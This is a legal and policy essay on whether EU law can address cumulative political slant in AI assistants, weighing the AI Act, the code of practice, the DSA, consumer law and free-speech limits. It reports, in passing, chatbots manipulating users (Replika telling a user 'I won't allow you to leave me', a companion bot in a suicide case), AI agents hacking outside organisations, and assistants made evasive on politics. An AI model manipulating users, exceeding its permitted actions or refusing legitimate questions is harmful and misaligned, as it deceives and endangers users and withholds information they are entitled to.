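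The company then writes scenarios for how each risk might occur. One might involve a popular model that leans towards nuclear power in the year before a referendum on new reactors. To analyse it, the company would gather outside evidence, such as studies of persuasion and surveys of users. It would also test the model, work out how the lean could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate". Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process.

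Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the results with the tiers it defined in its framework, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. CSET points out that companies choose their own tolerance for risk, though setting the tiers beforehand makes it harder to relax them when a release is due.

These tiers are a poor way to measure slant. For the four compulsory risks, a company must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. A tier for manipulation might be based on how often the model can change someone's mind when told to try. A model that puts the benefits of nuclear power first in six texts out of ten may be no better at changing minds than one that does so in five, so both would be in the same tier. The company may also include *propensities*, meaning how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't have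 to.

Slant would be easier to handle outside the four compulsory risks, because a company can use other criteria there if tiers don't suit the risk. It could decide, for instance, that no side of a contested question should come first in more than 55 percent of answers. But it would first have to accept that slant is a systemic risk.

### "Harmful manipulation" word by word

Appendix 1.4 of the code describes harmful manipulation as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

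"Enabling" suggests that someone manipulates people with the model's help, as when a campaign uses it to write thousands of tailored messages. The nuclear-power example may involve no such person. But the code's list of risk sources includes a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive, so the definition probably isn't limited to misuse by outsiders.

The biggest obstacle is the word "strategic", which ordinarily implies a plan. A lean that arose because raters liked a reassuring tone wasn't planned. The word "distortion" raises the baseline problem again, because a belief can only be distorted relative to an undistorted one, and the code doesn't define an undistorted belief about energy policy.

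The code's phrase "behaviour or beliefs" supports this view. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) summarises the third draft's version of the category as distortion of behaviour that caused significant harm on a large scale. The final version adds beliefs and drops the explicit reference to significant harm. An assistant that made people more favourable to reactors could therefore fall within the category even if nobody voted differently, whereas the ban in Article 5 requires both a distorted decision and likely significant harm. Severity still matters, because the company has to estimate it and signatories agree to consider it when interpreting unclear parts of the appendix.

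"Targeting large populations" is ambiguous, because an assistant answers whoever asks and so in one sense targets nobody. But the definition lists "personalised targeting" separately, as one of three possible means, which suggests that targeting a population doesn't require picking out individuals. A popular assistant has a large enough audience to qualify.

The listed means are alternatives, so persuasion using only true statements is enough. Even deception might not require a false statement, because the code defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs. For example, an assistant that often mentioned Finland's repository and never mentioned Flamanville could mislead many users about how reactor projects usually go.

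The rest of the definition emphasises "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect". The second phrase describes cumulative slant almost exactly. "Multi-turn interactions" probably refers to long conversations rather than a year of unrelated requests about bills and homework, but the definition gives them only as an example.

So the answer seems to depend on where the lean came from:

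- If the company chose to favour nuclear power, the lean is strategic and the definition probably covers it.
- If an interest group planted articles in the training data, the plan is the group's and the model enables it. This may be the clearest fit, and the code mentions checking training data for signs of such tampering.
- If the lean came from raters' tastes or an imbalance in internet text, "strategic" is a stretch. The case becomes less clear if the company later measures the lean and keeps it because users like it.

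The third case can be read more broadly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, interprets the code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The ordinary meaning favours leaving out accidental slant, but the purpose favours including it, because unintended slant can affect just as many people as planned slant. Even so, it would be strange if the word "strategic" made no difference.

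### Is slant specific to powerful models?

If accidental slant isn't harmful manipulation, it could still be one of the other systemic risks that a company has to look for. The capability condition applies directly to those risks. The code treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and depending on the model's reach as only a "contributing" one.

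On its face, slant fails this test, because a small, outdated model can put Flamanville in the first sentence and leave out Finland, and so can a newspaper columnist. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter would presumably agree, since they asked the Commission, in their statement on the final text, to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

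One reply is that an assistant reaches many people because it is capable. People bring it their bills, essays and letters because it is good at all of them, and a clumsy model with the same lean would have few users. This is true, but the same reasoning would make almost any fault in a popular product specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Act's wording supports a better reply. Article 3(65) refers to reach, and the Commission can designate a model partly because many people use it. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and disinformation as examples, though much weaker models can also produce them. If "specific" excluded every risk that a weaker model also creates, it would exclude several of the recital's own examples. Under a looser reading, a risk would count if high-impact capabilities made it substantially worse. Slant might then qualify if more capable models proved more persuasive or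 won more trust. Tsirtsis and colleagues are less optimistic about the existing law, and no EU court appears to have ruled on the point.

### What companies test

In 2025 Vanschoren described the evaluation of harmful manipulation as "in its early stages". The examples included OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into transferring money; OpenDeception, which simulates situations such as telephone fraud and product promotion; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. An assistant that consistently favoured one side on nuclear power could do well on all three, because it would not be cheating anyone or stating anything false.

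Companies have also differed on whether manipulation belongs in their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which is very different from the order of facts in an answer about electricity bills.

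OpenAI has since signed the code, so it must assess harmful manipulation whatever its own framework prioritises. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company set out in July how its safety work matches the code. Some companies test for political bias, and the code would allow them to use the results in this assessment.

Outsiders may struggle to find out whether a company considered slant. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and CSET criticises how little scrutiny this permits. The DSA is stricter here because a designated service must eventually publish the results of its risk assessment.

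The AI Office also discusses the code with companies in a Signatory Taskforce. The taskforce discussed manipulation scenarios in March 2026. Its July meeting covered monitoring models after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. That account does not list manipulation among the topics. Still, monitoring is probably a more promising way to detect slant than testing before release, because records of real use would include the bills and essays that a list of test questions could miss.

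### Elections and the length of the list

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls the code's treatment of elections too vague. The organisation welcomes the reference to democratic processes but wants a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", modelled on the DSA. It also objects to the drafting process, in which only 11 percent of participants represented civil society and nearly half came from industry.

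Its complaint that the code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation is slightly inaccurate. The code also lists democratic processes among the examples companies must draw on when they look for other risks. The complaint still has merit, because a company that considers such an example can conclude that the risk isn't systemic, but it can't skip the four compulsory risks.

A new category would not automatically cover slant either. Most threats the European Partnership for Democracy lists involve fakes or deliberate campaigns, such as deepfakes, forged election records and messages meant to keep people from voting. It comes closer to slant when it worries that models amplify existing biases and narrow public debate, and when it proposes that companies audit their models for bias.

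The drafting chairs make the fullest case for keeping the list of compulsory risks short. They regard frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and they designed the obligations for a handful of companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Signatories also have reason to prefer a short list, because for each compulsory risk they must define measurable tiers, run evaluations and write a justification that the AI Office can challenge. For slant, a company would have to choose its own baseline for all of this work.

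The list could still change. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in summer 2027. That review would be the obvious time to add civic discourse, or to clarify whether "strategic" excludes a lean that nobody planned.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence in which the Office can first demand documents and information, and can evaluate the model itself if those aren't enough. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first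 step, with formal powers for cases where these dialogues don't resolve the problem.

On 24 August the Office used these formal powers for the first time, asking companies that develop general-purpose models for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes questions about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release, but does not mention manipulation.

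Security incidents then took up much of the agenda. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments.

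Uuk also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers calling for full enforcement. They warn that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. The concern applies equally to a company's statement that its model has no significant lean.

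None of these reported steps concerns slant in lawful answers. The AI Office could raise the issue under its existing powers by asking a signatory for its manipulation scenarios and for any tests of how the model answers contested questions by default. If the company had found a small slant and judged it acceptable, the Office would have as much trouble proving it unacceptable as the Commission would under the DSA, because the code, like the DSA, sets no threshold for slant.

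## The view that new duties are needed

People who want new duties argue that a company can slant an assistant's answers without breaking any EU law, and they are mostly right. Their conclusion that the law can do nothing is less convincing, because two risk duties already require some companies to look for harmful effects of lawful answers.

### The accountability gap, law by law

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe "a severe accountability gap" in EU technology law. The gap concerns AI features that edit or explain posts on social networks, such as X's "Explain this post" and a LinkedIn button, since withdrawn, that polished users' drafts.

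They start with Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and to inform businesses that build on it. They find it unclear whether a provider has to test for a lean or disclose one. This seems right, because Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, mentions "methods to detect identifiable biases" only in connection with data and only "where applicable". A company could probably complete the required documentation without ever checking whether its model leans for or against nuclear power.

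They also think biased editing is unlikely to be a systemic risk under Article 55, because they understand such risks as illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation. They attribute this list to Article 3(65), but it resembles the examples in recital 110, which are broader. Their footnote quotes the recital's reference to harmful bias but omits the one to negative effects on democratic processes. They also don't discuss the code of practice or its harmful-manipulation category. Their conclusion may still be correct because of Article 3(65)'s condition about high-impact capabilities, though they don't give this reason.

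On elections, they point out that nobody built these features to influence votes, so the Act's high-risk rules don't apply. They add that the Act could apply if research established a causal link. That is doubtful, because the election rule depends on what a system is intended for, which evidence of its effects would not prove.

They find Article 50(4) "somewhat more helpful". It requires a label on AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They expect platforms will rarely have to comply.

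Their argument is weakest on the DSA. They accept that X and LinkedIn must assess systemic risks, undergo audits and give vetted researchers access to data. They doubt that judges would count biased editing as a systemic risk, partly because nobody has proved that it affects public debate and partly because misinformation and disinformation have to be false or misleading. But Article 34(1)(c) covers foreseeable effects on civic discourse and doesn't require falsehood. The DSA also applies more easily to their examples than to ChatGPT, because the features run inside designated platforms and nobody has to decide whether an assistant is a search engine.

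They doubt that the EU will enforce its rules anyway. Platforms have dropped a commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data, and Microsoft and Google refuse to follow the EU's fact-checking rules. These are fair reasons for pessimism, although the commitments came from a voluntary disinformation code. As evidence that X has broken the DSA, they cite a news report of a €120 million fine, which is also evidence that the Commission sometimes enforces it.

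The biggest omission is the AI Act's ban on manipulation in Article 5, which already applies. Anyone who says that slant is legal has to explain why the ban doesn't cover it. The ban's strict conditions may well be the reason, but Tsirtsis and colleagues don't give one.

A narrower gap therefore remains. Providers of the largest services and the most capable models must look for risks, which arguably include slant. No rule entitles a user to an even-handed answer about reactors or defines what counts as one. An assistant with fewer than 45 million EU users, built on a model below the AI Act's threshold, will normally be subject to neither risk duty, however slanted it is. The cautious wording of their legal analysis ("unlikely", "not clear") fits this narrower gap quite well, but their later statement that existing frameworks are "powerless" does not.

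### Harm that builds up over months

Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, does address Article 5 in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, focusing mainly on chatbots that people use for emotional support. Krook cites the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which says that significant harm can include harms that accumulate over time, and recital 29 of the final Act keeps the phrase. The ban could therefore cover months of conversation in which no single message does much damage, but Krook expects that in practice it will rarely be possible to prove a breach.

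The main example is a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. An authority would have to show that the system used purposefully manipulative techniques and that the conversations caused his death. He was already in despair, so the cause is hard to isolate. His death also did not serve the company's aim of holding its users' attention.

Krook finds more support in the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm to her, and the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Krook treats this finding as a precedent for the idea that an algorithm can cause harm cumulatively. A British coroner's conclusion does not bind EU courts, so "precedent" is too strong. The inquest does show that an official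 inquiry can accept this kind of reasoning when it is investigating a death and has a record of what the person saw.

The nuclear-power example involves no comparable injury. A user reads perhaps a few dozen mildly slanted texts in a year and may end up slightly more favourable to reactors. If causation is difficult to prove in the Belgian case, it must be far more difficult here. Many people would also deny that the result is a harm.

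Krook is too pessimistic about the ban's scope. The article describes it as covering systems with the objective of distorting behaviour, but the final text covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so. This makes the ban easier to apply to slant that nobody planned, though its other conditions must still be met.

Krook also considers data protection law, which could hinder long-term manipulation because a chatbot that manipulates one person over months has to keep data about them. It would not hinder an assistant that favors the same views with every user, since this requires no personal data.

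### Consumer law needs a transaction

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers what traders do to consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, leading them to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

OpenAI is plainly a trader, and the term "transactional decision" is broad. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that it includes the decision to enter a shop. According to Krook, the Commission's guidance extends it to spending more time on a website. Krook also recounts the researcher Claire Boine's experience with Replika, a companion chatbot. It sent her blurred sexual images and encouraged her to subscribe to see them. When she talked about deleting the app, it replied, "I won't allow you to leave me". Consumer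 law seems suited to both the encouragement to subscribe and the reply, because they concern paying for a service or leaving it.

It is much less suited to a lean on nuclear power. Becoming more favourable to reactors isn't a transactional decision, and neither is writing to a member of parliament or voting. The directive could apply at the edges:

- If an electricity supplier secretly paid for favourable wording in answers about bills, the company might be engaging in hidden advertising.
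- If the company sold subscriptions by promising a politically neutral assistant while knowing that it leaned, the promise might mislead buyers about a main feature of the product.

The second possibility would use the company's own claim as the baseline, but the company could comply by dropping the claim and keeping the slant.

Liability law has a similar limit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that a claimant would have to show a loss such as death, injury, damaged property or corrupted data. A slight change in a user's opinion about energy policy is not a loss of this kind.

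### Broadcasting law needs a broadcaster

British broadcasting law comes closer to what the critics want, because it regulates the balance of lawful content. The Communications Act 2003 requires television and radio services to show due impartiality on political and industrial controversies and on current public policy, which includes whether to build reactors. Ofcom, the media regulator, sets out the details in its Broadcasting Code.

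"Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Ofcom does not require equal time for every view, so a programme can give more weight to the better-supported side. A broadcaster can also achieve balance over a series of linked programmes instead of within each one. If a channel ran a series of ten accurate documentaries on energy, and eight dwelt on the benefits of nuclear power and barely mentioned costs, Ofcom could consider the series as a whole and find a breach. In serious cases it can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence.

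If an assistant gave viewers the same information in text, Ofcom would have no such power, because the duty applies to broadcasting services and the company needs no broadcasting licence to run an assistant. The duty does not cover British newspapers either, and many of them are openly partisan. An assistant that answers in text is arguably more like a newspaper than a television channel, although newspaper readers usually know which way their paper leans.

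EU media law offers no obvious substitute. Wachter and colleagues conclude that text-only models fall outside the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Models that produce images or video resemble the services it covers, but their developers lack editorial responsibility for the output, and the output may not be part of a programme. Treating assistants as part of the press could bring a duty to be accurate and impartial. Courts have interpreted "journalist" broadly. For example, the Court of Justice held that a man who filmed police officers and posted the video on YouTube might qualify. But he chose what to publish, and nobody at an AI company chooses an assistant's individual answers.

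### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and two colleagues propose a new legal duty to fill the gap. All three also worked on the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent assessments of the law.

Their proposed duty is aimed at "careless speech", meaning answers that a model presents as authoritative without enough care for the truth. Despite the duty's name, this includes answers that are "strictly speaking factually correct but incomplete", and answers that rely mainly on one school of thought where others exist. An answer about the cost of new reactors that left out Flamanville could therefore count as careless speech. They regard the damage as cumulative and collective, so theirs is one of the few proposals designed for something like slant.

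To see whether such a duty could develop from existing law, they look at professions and institutions that already must be accurate. They find the most promising model in archives and libraries, which have to keep accurate records and represent diverse sources. They also draw on a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The suggestions reflected what other users had typed, but the Federal Court of Justice held that users still expect them to have some real connection to the search. By analogy, a company could not excuse its model's answers merely by explaining that the model predicts text.

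The three authors acknowledge that the analogy has limits. The case concerned a man's reputation, and Google had to act only after someone notified it of the problem. Notification would work badly for slant, because there is no single offending answer to report. A campaign group would have to send the company statistics instead.

The main objection is that truth doesn't settle which true fact should come first. The definition by Wachter and colleagues refers to missing "vital context", and somebody has to decide what is vital. An answer about construction costs can hardly omit Flamanville, though an answer about radiation could, and most questions are less clear. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide the alignment of models with truth. Wachter described the aim as "public governance of truth in LLMs" (University of Oxford, 2024), a phrase likely to alarm anyone who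 doubts that the state should have a role here.

### Competition and user choice

Kuenzler and Schmid share some of that alarm. They worry that rules about content push companies to act as editors and make it easier for governments to pressure them. They would still apply existing laws with bias in mind, using external audits and tests such as GermanPartiesQA, which compares a model's answers with the positions of German political parties. But they put more emphasis on competition and product design.

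Their main tool is the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest digital companies, called "gatekeepers". They want the EU to add language models to the services the Act covers. Gatekeepers then could not unfairly favour their own assistants, and smaller developers might gain access to data they need. If many assistants lean in different directions, no single company's slant dominates public debate.

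Competition works only if the assistants lean in different directions, and the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. A dozen competing assistants could all put the benefits of nuclear power first. Competition also depends on customers noticing a defect and switching, and users can't detect that an assistant favors one side in six texts out of ten. Kuenzler and Schmid concede that competition is not the same as removing bias. It would probably work best against a slant found in only one company's assistant, such as one written into its system prompt.

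They would combine competition with user control. Users would have some say over data, training and evaluation, and could set some of the parameters that shape what they see. For instance, an assistant might offer a setting that always gives the best case for each side, or one that answers from a chosen political viewpoint. The second setting is technically fairly simple. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added an ideological viewpoint to a model's instructions, its bias shifted in the expected direction.

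Users can at least see a slant they have chosen, and the state would not have to define neutrality. But people tend to leave default settings alone, so most would still get the slant the company had built in. Those who did choose might pick the viewpoint they already hold. Kuenzler and Schmid themselves warn that answers tailored to users' preferences can create echo chambers. A setting that shows both sides seems better than a menu of ideologies, but someone would have to decide which questions have two sides.

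### An impartiality duty for assistants

Legislators could instead extend something like the British broadcasting rule on "due impartiality" to large assistants. Ofcom can judge balance across several programmes, so a regulator could look for cumulative slant across thousands of an assistant's answers. Due impartiality does not mean equal time, so an assistant would not have to present the evidence as evenly divided when it isn't.

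Assistants would be harder to monitor in practice than broadcasters. Ofcom can watch a recording of a broadcast, which is public and the same for everyone. An assistant writes a different answer for each person, in private, so a regulator would have to rely on its own test questions or on access to users' conversations, and that access would raise privacy concerns.

Impartiality is also the wrong standard for some of what assistants do. If a user asks for a letter urging a member of parliament to oppose a new reactor, a balanced letter would be useless. The right standard there is faithfulness to the user's opinion, so the assistant should make the user's case without strengthening or weakening it. A sensible duty would therefore need one standard for answering questions and another for drafting, but many requests, like the child's essay, fall between the two. Even a duty that solved these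 problems would have to satisfy the law on free expression, because it would let the state judge whether lawful speech is balanced.

### Publishing the instructions

A more modest proposal would require companies to publish their system prompts and any document that sets out the values or political behaviour they want from the model. Nobody would have to define neutrality. The audit of Grok's abortion claims was possible because X had published its prompt. Signatories of the EU's code already give this material to the AI Office, so publishing it would take them little extra work, although some would object that it helps rivals or people who want to get around safeguards.

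The objection is that reading the instructions may not reveal much. The guideline responsible for Grok's lean also included the instruction to "remain objective" and didn't mention abortion. Its effect showed up only in testing, so a disclosure duty would be more useful if it came with access for testers. Publishing the instructions would reveal even less about a lean that came from training data or raters' tastes, because nobody would have written it down.

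Labels for users are another form of disclosure, and the evidence on them is discouraging. Krook describes a study funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when they saw notices that it used AI. A more specific label, such as "This assistant may lean towards nuclear power", might work better, but the company would have to measure the lean first.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a major reform of consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also let the Commission itself investigate the most widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

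Article 10, the most relevant provision, would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the similar ban in Article 25 of the DSA, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including OpenAI.

It would probably still miss the nuclear-power example because, as with Article 25, the order of facts in an answer is hard to describe as interface design. The words "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour" also suggest that it covers only economic deception and manipulation. It might well cover a chatbot that begs its user not to cancel a subscription, but probably not one that makes its user more favourable to reactors.

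The Commission could later add to a blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law. This might be useful against undisclosed promotion in an assistant's answers, for example. Adding political slant would be far more contentious, because the Commission cannot use this kind of power to change the essential elements of a law.

Two other parts of the proposal are related to gradual persuasion. Article 12 would restrict advertisements targeted using sensitive data, which include political opinions. An energy company could then not aim advertisements at users whose conversations suggested that they opposed nuclear power, but the restriction would not apply to the answers beside the advertisements. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. An agent that chose an electricity contract for its user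 would be making an economic decision, and a lean towards nuclear power could affect which supplier it picked. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when agents act for them.

In May 2026 a policy brief from DSA Observatory (2026) proposed a broader reform, which would widen the definition of commercial practices to capture "all influences, designs, and interactions" that a "citizen-consumer" meets online. Read literally, this would include an assistant's answer about reactors, along with almost everything else on the internet. Consumer authorities would then be judging political content, for which they have neither the expertise nor an obvious mandate. The Commission's proposal remains a law about commercial practices. The Parliament and the Council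 have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so even its narrower protections are unlikely to reach users before 2028.

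## The view that the law should stay out

Most of the proposals above would give a public authority some say over how an assistant presents true facts and lawful opinions. Opponents consider that worse than slant. They argue that a regulator can't correct slant without preferring some opinions to others, and that companies facing large fines will make their assistants evasive about politics. The first argument is strong against rules that prescribe balanced answers, but much weaker against duties to test for slant or disclose it. The second is plausible but rests mostly on predictions.

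### The state as editor

Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes a detailed American version of the argument in *AI + 1A*. The "1A" is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Barthold accepts that a model trained on a skewed set of views will tend to reproduce them, but objects to letting the state choose a better set. Barthold calls the idea that people have a right to see their opinions reflected in training data or outputs "media socialism".

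Suppose a regulator finds that an assistant puts the benefits of nuclear power first in six texts out of ten, and orders the company to bring that down to five. The order would make the company open more texts with the case against reactors because an official thinks the public should hear that case first more often, so it is less neutral than it looks. A later government might want the figure raised to seven.

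Barthold therefore asks readers on the left and the right to imagine this power in their opponents' hands. Barthold's current example is Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcasters. According to Barthold, Carr has used the agency's powers to threaten television networks over late-night comedy and over their reporting on the war in Iran. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, similarly warns that if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what these systems may tell people.

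Some Europeans also hold this view. In *EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, published on the Swedish site Femte juli the day the Commission designated ChatGPT, Alexandersson (2026) objected that the EU was regulating ChatGPT with a law written before ChatGPT existed. Alexandersson argues that somebody will have to decide what counts as true, which isn't always obvious, but concedes that this probably happens already in some sense, since OpenAI trains its models to prefer some answers to others. The disagreement is over whether the Commission should influence those choices as well.

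### The charge that the DSA is censorship

American officials go further and call the DSA a censorship law. The charge appears in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee that draws on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. The committee published a sequel, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), the following February. The announcement of the sequel, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), alleges that the Commission used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press platforms into changing their worldwide moderation rules, which also apply to Americans' posts.

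At a committee hearing the next day, Price (2026), in *Can't Run; Can't Hide*, described the Commission's aim as "worldwide narrative control". Price is a lawyer at ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy group. The US government had already acted on this charge in December 2025, when the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and on several leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

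Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejects all this in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, writing that there is no censorship and no discrimination against particular viewpoints. The committee's Democratic members defend the DSA more specifically in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, describing it as a law that requires companies to remove illegal content, much as American law does with child sexual abuse material.

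That defence does not work for cumulative slant, which is lawful. Anyone who wants the DSA to cover it has to defend the more contentious claim that the Commission may question a company about the combined effect of lawful speech.

The two sides are arguing mainly about posts on social networks, and "censorship" is a poor description of a risk assessment, which doesn't remove answers or punish users. The allegation about private meetings is more relevant to assistants. If Commission staff told OpenAI informally that its answers on energy seemed too favorable to nuclear power, the company might change them to avoid an investigation, and there would be no published decision for a court to review. Critics of the Commission can't be sure that this will happen with assistants, but users would have trouble finding out if it did.

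The American government's position isn't entirely consistent, since it has also set rules on the political leanings of models that federal agencies buy.

### Will companies make assistants evasive?

Alexandersson predicts that the DSA will give Europeans a less useful ChatGPT, designed to reduce regulatory risk. The Act doesn't prescribe how OpenAI should change ChatGPT, but its duties are vague, so OpenAI has reason to choose measures that are easy to defend to a regulator. The company might scan each question before it reaches the model and each answer before the user sees it. It might also favour established news media and official sources in web searches, especially around elections.

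In the nuclear-power example, the assistant might decline to say whether the country should build reactors, offer a bland list of considerations, or refuse to draft the letter to the member of parliament. Some of these precautions would introduce their own slant. Official sources on nuclear power, for example, are likely to be more favourable in France, which plans new reactors, than in Germany, which closed its last ones in 2023. Refusing isn't neutral either, because someone who greatly overestimates deaths from nuclear accidents will go on doing so if the assistant won't discuss them.

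*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) explains why the deterrent effect of liability could be stronger for AI companies than for publishers. A newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, but an AI developer can't, so a developer that fears liability has to use broad restrictions, such as closing off whole subjects. Tone, who writes for FIRE, cites a case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of liability could deter people from writing about anything practical.

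Tone is writing about lawsuits over harmful answers, and one tracker counts nearly 100 of these against AI developers. The DSA's risk duty works differently, because no single answer about reactors can put a company in breach. The company must also consider users' freedom to receive information, so a blanket refusal to discuss energy would be hard to justify in a risk assessment. Commercial pressure also discourages evasiveness, at least while people can switch to a more forthcoming assistant.

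Still, a slanted answer is more likely than a dull one to cause a scandal and prompt a regulator to investigate. A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover gives a company good reason to prefer dull answers. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how often the same assistant refuses political questions before and after January 2027, in the EU and elsewhere.

### The European test

European law permits some restrictions on speech. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses nearly the same words and binds 46 countries. The Charter right must be at least as protective as the Convention right, so the EU's Court of Justice pays close attention to the European Court of Human Rights. Companies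 can rely on both rights.

Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a restriction that leaves the essence of the right intact and meets these conditions:

- **Legality:** a law provides for the restriction, clearly enough for people to foresee what it requires of them.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves a recognised public interest or protects other people's rights.
- **Necessity:** it can achieve that aim, and no milder measure would do so equally well.
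- **Proportionality:** the benefit justifies the burden on speech.

The requirement that a restriction have a legitimate aim is the easiest condition to meet. The European Court of Human Rights accepts media pluralism as a reason to restrict speech, and ensuring a fair public debate about reactors is a similar aim, though reducing public support for them would not be. The possible measures differ considerably in how well they meet the other conditions.

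A *ban* on answers that consistently favour one side would probably fail, because a company couldn't foresee when a series of true statements would become illegal, and because milder measures are available. The European Court of Human Rights also leaves governments little room to restrict debate on matters of public interest. It did uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio in *Animal Defenders International* (2013), but by nine votes to eight. That ban covered paid advertisements in two media, and campaigners could still make their case by other means.

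A *balance requirement* has better prospects than its opponents might expect. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Moldova could revoke the licence of a television channel whose news bulletins persistently favoured one party. The regulator had tried lighter penalties first. But the case concerned a licensed broadcaster's news, and the Convention expressly allows states to license broadcasting. A requirement for assistants might survive if it covered only direct questions about public policy, applied only to the largest assistants, and let the regulator judge many answers together. Even then, the law would have to define balance clearly enough to satisfy the first condition.

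A risk assessment doesn't require any particular answer, so it burdens speech less, though it still burdens it. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on Poland's challenge to a duty that the EU's copyright directive placed on platforms. The Court held that the duty limited free expression even though platforms could choose how to comply, because in practice large platforms could comply only by filtering uploads. It upheld the duty because the directive included enough safeguards for lawful content. By analogy, a duty to assess slant would probably be upheld, but a court might object if the Commission's demands left OpenAI no realistic option except to block political answers.

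A *disclosure-only* rule, such as one requiring the company to publish its system prompt and the results of tests for a lean, should pass most easily. The company could still favour reactors as long as it reported doing so. The evidence on labels suggests that disclosure may not achieve much, but if it did work, a ban or a balance requirement would be harder to justify as necessary.

### What the First Amendment allows

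American courts are much more hostile to the first two measures. When a law restricts speech because of its content, they normally apply *strict scrutiny*, a test that few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

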